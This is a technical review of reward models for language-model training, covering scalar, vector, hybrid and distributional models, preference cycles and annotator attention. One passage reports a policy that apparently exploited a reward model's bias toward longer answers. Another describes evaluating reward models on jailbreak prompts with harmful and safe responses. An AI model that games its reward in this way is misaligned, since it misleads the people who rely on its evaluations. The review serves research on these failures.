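Zhang and colleagues tested expressiveness on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. A response's four ratings can differ widely. One answer about an arts centre in Mississippi got 5 for honesty because it was confident and detailed, but 2 for instruction following because it brought in unrelated institutions. The researchers looked for sets of three responses in which, for example, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They labelled each pair according to the rating used for it.

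On four datasets of this kind, each with between 216 and 363 instances, the General Preference Model got 100% of the preferences right, and the Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in such a cycle right, or 67%. The ranking A, B, C, for example, gets A over B and B over C right but is wrong about C and A. Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but three of the four, at about 62%, were fairly close to this limit.

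The experiment confirms that the vector model can store cycles that a scalar model can't. It is much weaker evidence about people, because no person or AI model in the experiment preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The cycles arose because the researchers changed the criterion from one pair to the next. They also trained the vector model for 50 passes over a few hundred instances and tested it on different pairs from the same dataset, so its perfect scores do not show that it could predict cycles among new responses.

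#### RewardBench and a stronger baseline

On RewardBench, the General Preference Model appeared to have a large advantage over Bradley-Terry with a small base model. With Gemma 2B, the average score rose from 74.85% to 82.29%, and nearly all of the gain came from the two chat sections and reasoning. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose only from 90.56% to 91.90%. The General Preference Model's scores are the best from four vector lengths.

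A later study suggests that a weak baseline accounts for much of the larger gap. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, retrained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons from the same Skywork collection and tried vectors of two and four coordinates:

| Base model and study | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 |
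| Gemma 2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 |

The advantage with the 2B model shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2, mostly because the retrained Bradley-Terry model scored almost 5 points higher. Cycles can't explain the remaining advantage, since RewardBench pairs one better response with one worse one. The additional coordinates may instead make the network easier to train.

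#### Longer answers from the trained policy

Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of reward model to train Llama 3 8B. They used two training algorithms and two sizes of reward model, with three rounds of training for each combination, for a total of 12 comparisons. Both algorithms reward a response for how well it does on average against other samples from the policy, an approach related to Nash training. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT model compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

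The General Preference Model led to a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate. On that measure, the General Preference Model was behind in 10 of the 12 comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and in 8 when GPT-4o-mini was.

The pattern is clearest in the last round of one algorithm, with 8B reward models. The policy trained with the General Preference Model wrote answers 65% longer than those of the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model. It had a higher raw win rate (41.5% against 38.6%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (39.0% against 40.4%). On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, it scored 7.54, below the Bradley-Terry policy's 8.26 and the 8.03 that Llama scored before this training.

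Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture the value of comprehensive answers that address several aspects of a prompt. The MT-Bench result suggests instead that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward longer answers. When the researchers changed the training objective to account for length, the two length-controlled win rates were almost the same, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

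### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Most people who think preferences can be cyclic also accept that some responses are just better than others. Huang and colleagues therefore combine a scalar score with a vector comparison in what they call the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model:

s(A over B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + ⟨R v(A), v(B)⟩

The first part can only express a ranking, and the second is meant to express cycles. The design draws on a result from game theory that any table of pairwise scores splits into two such parts in exactly one way. A response's scalar score is its average pairwise score against all the responses, counting the comparison with itself as zero. The cyclic part is what remains of the pairwise scores after subtracting the differences between these averages.

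For example, suppose that s(A over B) is 2, s(B over C) is 2, and s(A over C) is only 1. The averages are:

r(A) = (0 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1

r(B) = (−2 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 0

r(C) = (−1 − 2 + 0) / 3 = −1

These scores differ by 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Subtracting these differences from the original table leaves 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −1 for A over C, which is a cycle of strength 1.

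People with these preferences would pick A over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% of the time and A over C 73% of the time, so their choices would not form a cycle. Most people would prefer C to A only if the cyclic part were stronger than 2. But a Bradley-Terry model that fitted the first two percentages would predict 98% for the third. Scalar models can therefore misjudge the strength of preferences even when there is a clear ranking, so the argument from expressiveness does not depend only on how often real preferences form cycles.

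#### A response that beats the whole cycle

Huang and colleagues argue that the General Preference Model has trouble representing a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two coordinates, it can't. For a response D to beat A, B and C, their vectors would all have to lie in the half-circle ahead of D's, but vectors within a half-circle form a ranking, so A, B and C couldn't form a cycle.

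Four coordinates are enough, because the model can use one pair for the cycle and the other for D's superiority. Huang and colleagues claim that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle that a model cannot represent together with a dominant response. Their proof is less convincing than the two-coordinate argument because it assumes that the members of the cycle have the same circular arrangement in every pair of coordinates. With at least four coordinates, a model could represent the cycle in one pair and use another for D's superiority.

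The hybrid model makes the problem easy in any case. Suppose A, B and C have scalar scores of 0 and form the cycle from before, while D has a scalar score of 3. If the vector part can change the difference between two responses by at most 1, D leads each of the others by at least 2. It therefore beats each of them at least 88% of the time, even though A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle.

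A scalar score is equivalent to a vector of the form (r, 1), so a General Preference Model with two more coordinates could represent everything the hybrid can, if its vectors were free to vary in length. But the hybrid has a built-in score for the ranking, which may make the ranking easier to learn.

An experiment with constructed preferences supports this. Huang and colleagues again used UltraFeedback ratings to find three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Both kinds of model first learned which response was dominant, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid learned the dominant response faster and reached a higher final accuracy than a General Preference Model with four coordinates. A General Preference Model with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

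#### Results on ordinary preferences

The gains were smaller on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which most items require the model to pick the best of four responses. With Gemma 2B, the hybrid averaged 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, the hybrid averaged 71.0% and the other two both averaged 70.1%.

Huang and colleagues emphasise the benchmark's Ties section, which tests whether a model treats several correct answers as about equally good. The 8B hybrid scored 74.51% on this section, and both rivals scored 73.53%. The section's reported scores are all consistent with a test of 102 items, which would put the hybrid ahead by one item. Some design changes also mattered as much as the hybrid idea itself. One version of the 8B hybrid that did not scale its vectors to length one scored 71.25%, more than any version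 of the full design.

In practice, ranking and cycles are not fully separated either. The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). The part meant for cycles evidently included some of the ranking, so its size is not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

Using the hybrid as the reward for training a policy improved the win rate with one base model but not the other. After three rounds with reward models built on Gemma 2B, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 43.0% with the hybrid, 40.3% with the General Preference Model and 40.1% with Bradley-Terry. With reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the hybrid's 40.6% matched Bradley-Terry and was slightly below the General Preference Model's 41.1%.

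Huang and colleagues got higher win rates, 44.8% and 41.9%, by changing the weights of the two parts between rounds. In round t, they multiplied the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ranking part's weight never fell below 1.58. When they reversed the schedule with the 8B reward model, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, the win rate dropped to 38.7%. The best policies in these experiments thus came from rewards that were mostly scalar.

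## The case for predicting a distribution of scores

Unlike a joint model, a distributional model usually takes one response at a time as input, but it returns more than one number. An average rating of 3 out of 5 can describe an answer that everyone finds mediocre, or one that half of readers love and half hate. A scalar model may give both answers the same score, although a developer might want a person to check the divisive one before using it.

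Researchers use the word "distribution" for three things. Opinion spread is the range of scores that different people would give the same response. Model uncertainty comes from how little a model has learned about responses of a certain kind, and it shrinks as the training data grows. Choice probabilities are the chances that people pick each candidate response, such as 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. Scalar models already predict choice probabilities by applying a softmax to their scores, so the main potential benefit of distributional models is estimating opinion spread and model uncertainty.

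Ordinary preference data has only one label per pair, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person. For that, they need the same people to judge the same responses more than once. Ratings of one response by several people better reflect how much opinions differ, although they also include careless mistakes.

### A mean and a spread for each response

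In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied. They prove that an ordinary reward model combines judgements from different contexts by a voting rule called Borda count. To capture the spread of opinion, they instead train a model to predict how a response's score varies across those contexts. This variation would remain even with unlimited data, so it is distinct from model uncertainty.

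In the simpler of their two versions, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. To predict a choice, the model treats each score as an independent draw from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, and the higher draw wins:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training maximises the likelihood of the annotators' choices, as with the Bradley-Terry model. The formula is the same as Thurstone's Gaussian formula, except that the size of the error can differ between responses.

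Suppose A's mean score is one point higher than B's. A wins with probability 0.76 if both standard deviations are 1, and 0.64 if both are 2. A Bradley-Terry model would need score gaps of 1.15 and 0.57 to match these probabilities, so it would record greater disagreement as a smaller difference in quality.

The response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, however large the standard deviations are, so this version cannot represent a cycle.

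The categorical version can represent cyclic preferences. Its network assigns a probability to each score in a fixed, evenly spaced list, which had ten scores in the experiments. The chance that response A beats response B is the total probability of all combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Suppose A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. All three have a mean of 5, so the cycle disappears if a developer reduces each distribution to its average.

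### What comparisons reveal about the spread

A model can learn something about spread from comparisons because a divisive response beats stronger opponents and loses to weaker ones more often than a less divisive response with the same mean. Take two responses with a mean of 1, one with a standard deviation of 3 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. Against an opponent with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the divisive response wins 26% of the time and the other wins 8%. Against an opponent with a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation, the divisive response loses 26% of the time and the other loses 8%.

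Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed this with a toy problem in which the alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's score always equals the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, the score is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Both versions of the model correctly predicted high variance only for the upper range. Real preference data is much sparser, so the model has to estimate the spread of a response's scores from data on similar responses.

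Even with unlimited comparisons, no method that learns only from them can always recover the true average scores. One of the paper's proofs uses two cases to show this. In the first, half of the judgements put B three points above A and half put it one point below. In the second, half put B one point above A and half put it three points below. B has the higher average in the first case and the lower average in the second, but the comparisons are identical because people split evenly between A and B in both.

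Comparisons also do not determine the scale or zero point of the scores. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. Some Gaussian models use anchors to set the scale and zero point.

One useful measure does not depend on the units. Siththaranjan and colleagues define

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

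The statistic r² is the share of the variation in scores that is explained by the text of the response, and the rest, 1 − r², is attributed to hidden context. If responses A, B and C have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, r² is 0.40. With standard deviations of 2, it is 0.14. A developer can treat a low r² as a warning that a dataset combines conflicting judgements, but can't tell from it why they conflict, because hidden context includes random errors by a single annotator as well as lasting differences between people.

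### When scores are not independent

The model's formula assumes that A's and B's scores vary independently. Suppose half of a café's customers like only iced drinks and the other half like only hot ones. An iced latte, an iced mocha and a hot tea each please half of the customers, so all three have the same distribution of scores. A menu with the latte and the tea has a drink that each customer likes, but a menu with the latte and the mocha has one for only half of them. A model that stores a separate distribution for each drink cannot distinguish these menus, because it doesn't record that the same customers like the latte and the mocha.

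Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, raise this objection about tasks with several steps, where the rewards add up. Separate distributions make a sequence that favours one group at every step look the same as one that favours each group in turn. They accept that the problem does not arise when chatbots are trained on single responses, as is usual, because the risk of one output depends only on its own distribution.

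This concession is too generous, because the assumption of independence also affects how the model learns those distributions. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores, the variance of their difference is

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

If A's mean score is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, A wins with probability 0.76 when the scores are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because strict annotators mark both responses down, the probability is 0.84. With a correlation of −1, because everyone who likes A dislikes B, it is 0.69. A model that assumes independence can fit those last two probabilities only by changing the means or the standard deviations. It will tend to understate the spread when scores rise and fall together, and overstate it when they move in opposite directions.

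Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose learning a set of reward functions instead, so that each function can represent one group's opinion of every response. Their method needs no record of who belongs to which group. It starts with random candidate functions and goes through the recorded preferences in a random order. At each preference, it drops the candidates that get it wrong, unless all the remaining ones do, until one is left. It repeats this with new orders, which favour different functions, then makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again.

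### Conflicting labels and jailbreaks

The main experiment in *Distributional Preference Learning* tests whether a model can detect that annotators followed two different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They found that the prompts revealed the criterion, since most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time.

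They then trained reward models from Llama 2 7B on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness alone, 0.77 on harmlessness alone and 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, as expected. But an r² value alone doesn't show whether the labels mix criteria, since the mean-and-variance version had 0.53 on the combined data and the categorical version had 0.53 on harmlessness alone.

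The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 jailbreaks, each with one safe response and one harmful response, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful one. They scored responses with the distributional models in two ways, using either the mean or the 1% quantile, which is the value that a response's score has a 1% chance of falling below. They call the second method risk-averse.

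The 1% quantile of a bell curve is its mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets −2.7, and a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −0.2. The refusal ranks higher despite its lower mean because its scores under the two criteria differ less.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
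|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Risk-averse scoring reduced the categorical model's failures from 60 prompts to 25, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since with mean scoring both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the scalar model did. The fairest comparison is between the scalar model, which failed on 47 prompts, and the risk-averse categorical model, which failed on 25 but was two points less accurate on helpfulness.

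A developer who knows which criterion each label followed could train two reward models and combine them. The distributional approach is more useful when nobody recorded the criterion, or when annotators interpreted the same instructions differently. Risk aversion worked well on jailbreaks because the divisive responses were the harmful ones. But it penalises every divisive response, so it would also penalise a harmless political joke that only some readers enjoy.

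### Reading a distribution from rating tokens

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a categorical model that needs no new output layer. It takes a language model's next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 and rescales them to add up to one. Training on pairs raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn independently for the rejected response. At inference, the score is the mean of the distribution. The continuous form of this approach reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when scores vary by independent Gumbel errors.

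In the cleanest comparison, the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and its results fell on every benchmark, by 1.1% to 2.1%. Using the most likely rating as the score, instead of the mean, caused a much larger drop of 8.7% to 17.5% because it produced so many ties. The distribution was therefore useful partly because its mean gave a finely graded score from nine coarse ratings.

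The paper interprets a wide distribution both as low confidence on the model's part and as disagreement among annotators. The training method makes either interpretation doubtful, because it counts a tie as a win for neither response. Suppose people choose A and B equally often. If the model rates both responses 5 with certainty, it gives neither any chance of winning, which is the worst possible fit. If it rates B 5 and splits A evenly between 1 and 9, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is the best possible fit. The model can therefore learn a distribution with two peaks for A even if everyone thinks A and B are equally good. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this bias by counting a tie as half a win, but both ways of scoring A and B then fit the comparisons equally well.

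The researchers also added labels of good, normal or bad to some responses, and trained the model to concentrate its probability on scores of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. On RewardBench, this raised the 32B model's accuracy at placing responses in the right category from 81.0% to 90.9%. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. In a test on role-play conversations, the extra labels helped more than the distribution did. A Bradley-Terry model with a margin in its loss averaged 67.9%, the distributional model 68.1%, and the distributional model with the extra labels 70.2%.

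### Learning a distribution from single ratings

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which scores AI-generated images, is more explicit about its distribution, describing it as the model's uncertainty over neighbouring scores rather than variation in annotators' opinions. Most of its training images have only one rating, on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

In principle, a model could learn how opinions vary from just one rating per image. If similar images went to different people at random, the ratings would vary, and the model could learn how often each one occurs. But Jin and colleagues designed their annotation process to remove this variation. Annotators match images to a shared set of rated examples, adjust their scores by comparing images for the same prompt, and submit them for a quality check. Each test image has several ratings, but the researchers discard the highest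 and lowest before combining the rest.

Z-Reward consists of a 27-billion-parameter teacher, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score, and a 9-billion-parameter student, which learns to reproduce the teacher's score distribution without writing any reasoning. The student needs only one output token, compared with about 750 for a model of the same size that reasons first. It correctly predicted which of two images people preferred 88.6% of the time, close to the teacher's 89.6%. A model of the student's size trained directly on the human scores reached 74.6%. Much of the student's gain over that model could come from having a larger teacher that reasons, rather than from predicting a distribution.

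Another comparison changed only how the researchers computed the reward during training. Using the mean of the distribution gave better accuracy than using the score the model wrote in its answer. A written score of 4 may stand for an average of 3.8 or 4.2, so it loses small differences that the mean preserves.

Jin and colleagues then trained an image generator to increase the student's average scores. Professional annotators compared its images with the original generator's on 400 prompts. The share they judged better exceeded the share they judged worse by 41.3 percentage points. The original generator had no reward training of this kind, so the result shows that the student's average scores are a useful reward, but not that they are better than a scalar model's.

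### Comparing predictions with repeated ratings

When several people rate the same response, we can directly test whether a model has learned how much their opinions vary. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two such datasets. In HelpSteer2-Disagreements, several people rate each response from 0 to 4. Their helpfulness ratings differ by at least two points on 43% of responses, and 24% of responses receive both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, several people compare the same two responses, and on 46% of pairs at least two of them prefer different responses overall. Disagreement depends heavily on what people are asked to judge, though. Annotators agreed completely about harmlessness on 87% of examples.

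Wang and colleagues argue that a single bell curve cannot describe opinions that form separate clusters. Their model uses diffusion, the technique many image generators use to turn random noise into a picture in small steps, but it produces a set of scores instead. An existing reward model, FsfairX, with its scoring layer removed, converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then uses these numbers to turn random noise into scores for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, in ten steps. It does this 32 times, starting from different noise each time, and the 32 results form the distribution. Scoring a response takes about 1.6 times as long as with FsfairX itself.

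They trained one version on 569,000 examples with ratings and another on 273,000 pairs. The pairs had no scores, so the researchers set the target for each chosen response one point above the target for the rejected one. They used the same gap whether the choice was unanimous or contested, so the targets don't reflect how much people disagreed.

Wang and colleagues compared the predictions of the ratings-trained version of the diffusion model with human ratings in HelpSteer2-Disagreements. One of their measures was the Wasserstein distance, which is how many rating points probability has to move, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 for the model and 1.03 for a baseline that ignored the response and always predicted the same overall distribution. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline did slightly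 better than the model on the two other measures.

The model also produced distributions with several peaks more often when people disagreed. It did so for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 56% of those whose ratings differed by two or more. Overall, 43% of responses have ratings that differ by two or more points. Among responses with several predicted peaks, that share rises only to about 53%, so the peaks are weak evidence that people disagree about any particular response.

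By default, the model also doesn't sample from the distribution it learned, because its guidance setting of 7 exaggerates the influence of the text on the scores. A setting of 1 would sample from that distribution and should therefore describe opinions most faithfully, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 65.6% to 57.6%.

#### How much disagreement can a model predict from text?

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained small networks to predict how much people's ratings of a text would vary, using datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The correlation between predicted and observed variance ranged from about 0.29 to 0.45 across datasets and methods. Predicting the variance directly worked about as well as predicting the whole distribution of ratings and calculating the variance from it.

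The models often underestimated disagreement on texts that divided people into opposing camps, which matter most to the argument for distributions. Disagreement might be more predictable than the low correlations suggest, because two of the three datasets averaged only four or five ratings per text, so their estimates of the true variance are noisy. Larger language models might also do better, and people may disagree about chatbot responses for more predictable reasons.

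#### Does the spread improve decisions?

Wang and colleagues also report better rankings. Their diffusion model averaged 66.2% across the benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for ArmoRM, a scalar model trained on the same data. FsfairX, whose network the diffusion model reuses, averaged 64.3%. Without one benchmark, RMB, the lead over FsfairX shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.8. The best scalar model in the comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averaged 76.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that leading reward models train on far more data than theirs.

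These averages use only the mean of the distribution. To test whether the rest of the distribution was useful, the researchers let the model skip the 30% of decisions where its samples disagreed most about the winner. Accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. But a scalar model could also skip decisions where the two scores are close, so comparing these two ways of choosing what to skip would be a more revealing test.

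When the model had to answer every time, the benefit almost disappeared. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean improved best-of-N accuracy by between 0.06 and 0.38 points. This penalty is much less risk-averse than the 1% quantile, and these benchmarks do not put helpfulness and harmlessness in conflict as the jailbreak prompts did.

The diffusion model also worked as a reward for reinforcement learning. A policy trained with it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for one trained with FsfairX and 71.5 for one trained with ArmoRM. But Wang and colleagues averaged all 32 samples and 19 attributes into one number before training the policy, so the reward contained no information about the spread.

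### Predicting how many people would choose each response

A developer who only needs to know how divided people are about a pair of responses can predict that directly, without assuming that either response has a score. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read two responses, A and B, and state the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer B. This choice probability already reflects any correlation between people's opinions of the two responses, so there is no need to assume that those opinions are independent. It does not show whether the people who prefer B would also agree with one another about a different pair.

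The method can learn from one vote per pair. If y is 1 when the annotator chose B and 0 when they chose A, a prediction p earns a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

Suppose 70% of people prefer B. A model that always predicts a probability of 1 for B scores 0.70 on average, one that predicts 0.5 scores 0.75, and one that predicts 0.7 scores 0.79, the highest possible average. A model can learn to predict 0.7 from single votes on many similar pairs, without the 70% figure in its training data.

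Li and colleagues compared two ways of using 50,000 votes to train a model. In one, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the model to imitate the resulting percentages. In the other, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning with the reward above. They then tested the models on about 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. With Gemma 2 9B, the root-mean-square error was 31 percentage points for the model trained on percentages and 28 for the one trained on single votes. The researchers attribute the lower error to the greater variety of prompts, although the two models also differed in their training method.

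Temperature scaling, a simpler adjustment that makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by one common factor, did almost as well on this measure. It brought Gemma's error to 29 points and gave a slightly lower calibration error than reinforcement learning did. The model trained with reinforcement learning was better at identifying which response most voters preferred, with 87% agreement compared with 81%. Its choice also stayed the same more often when the order of the responses was swapped, 89% of the time compared with 80%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning had a clearer lead on all of these measures.

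The votes in these experiments came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair while playing randomly chosen personas. The models therefore learned how Gemini's verdicts vary between personas, which may differ from how people disagree. Li and colleagues also tested their models on PandaLM, a dataset with three human judgements per pair. The Gemma model agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is good evidence that the Gemma model can predict which response is more popular, but it does not show whether the model can predict how many people prefer the other one.

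## Do human preferences over responses run in cycles?

A cycle can occur in one person's choices or in majority opinion. Different majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every individual has a consistent ranking. Reward models usually learn from the pooled labels of many annotators, so either kind of cycle is a problem for scalar scores if it appears in those labels.

### Majorities that cycle

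Suppose that three equally large groups rank three responses, from best to worst, as follows:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | A, B, C |
| Second | B, C, A |
| Third | C, A, B |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, although no individual's preferences are inconsistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

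If every person ranks A, B and C consistently, the majorities preferring A over B, B over C and C over A cannot all exceed two thirds. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the shares of people who hold each one add up to at most 200%. If all three shares were 70%, they would add up to 210%, so some people would have to have cyclic preferences of their own.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair is tied, scores can match every majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. Checking sets of three responses is enough, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Then A, B and C form a cycle if C beats A, and A, C and D form one if A beats C.

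### Breaking Bradley-Terry without a cycle

To predict which response most people prefer in each pair, scores only need to be in the right order. The Bradley-Terry model also has to match the size of each majority, which is much harder. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each has odds of 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that A beats C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, no Bradley-Terry scores fit their preferences exactly, even though those preferences contain no cycle.

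*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes three grades of transitivity that statisticians use for choice probabilities. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half. Weak transitivity requires that A also beat C with probability at least one half. Moderate transitivity requires that this probability be at least the smaller of the first two, and strong transitivity requires that it be at least the larger. The 60% example satisfies all three.

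Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for whether Bradley-Terry scores exist. It uses the log-odds of each choice, log(P / (1 − P)), which the Bradley-Terry model sets equal to the difference between two scores. Around a cycle of comparisons, those differences cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

If the observed log-odds around any cycle do not add up to zero, no set of scores fits them. In the 60% example, they add up to 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41. In the Condorcet paradox, each of the three log-odds is 0.69, so they add up to 2.08.

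Conversely, if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero, single scores can reproduce them. A researcher can give C a score of 0 and give every other response the total log-odds along any chain of comparisons from it to C. All chains from the same response give the same total, because following one chain to C and another back makes a cycle.

A nonzero sum does not mean that majorities cycle, because preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive (Singh and Davidov, 2024, *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*).

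### When annotators miss differences

Xing argues that people can fail this test even if they would all agree on the responses' true scores after careful thought. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in scores multiplied by an attention factor, plus any default tendency, such as favouring the response shown first. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, Bradley-Terry scores are just the true scores on a different scale. But attention varies between pairs because some differences are easy to see and others take work to find, and the log-odds then generally don't add up to zero.

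Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are subtle, perhaps because they depend on facts that few annotators check. In a version of Xing's example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. It ranks B first because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

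A pairwise model could learn these three percentages and correctly pick A, but it could not learn from them why A's majorities are narrow. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone are not enough to separate true differences from the effects of attention and defaults. Annotators might split almost evenly between two equally good answers, or between a sound answer and a subtly misleading one, and the labels would look the same. A joint model that reproduces human choices perfectly would therefore reproduce the annotators' oversights.

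Passing the test doesn't prove good judgement either. If annotators give every response in a familiar format the same bonus, Bradley-Terry scores can fully include that bonus, and the log-odds still add up to zero.

Xing supports the idea of uneven attention with data from an existing experiment. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive as others' to the same difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms could record response times to help identify close comparisons, though judging angles is much simpler than judging text.

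### How likely are majority cycles?

There are six ways to rank three responses. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixes of people holding these six rankings and found a majority cycle in about 6% of the mixes. They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If there are n responses and at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

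1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Much of the increase comes from having more chances to find a cycle. When three labellers rank three responses at random, a majority cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, and the chance that at least one cycles is 44%. With 300 responses, the chance is 99.7%. So the theorem can hold even if cycles are rare in any particular trio.

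The theorem assumes that each labeller has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently of the other labellers' rankings. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. People would then have no shared idea of quality, and a nonsensical answer would be as likely to win as a good one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic.

The other version is more realistic because it allows some responses to be better than others. Each labeller's ranking is drawn from the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking through repeated softmax choices. The strengths of the responses must stay within fixed limits however many responses there are. But in a very large population of such labellers, the share who prefer A to B follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so the population's preferences have no cycles and scalar scores describe them perfectly.

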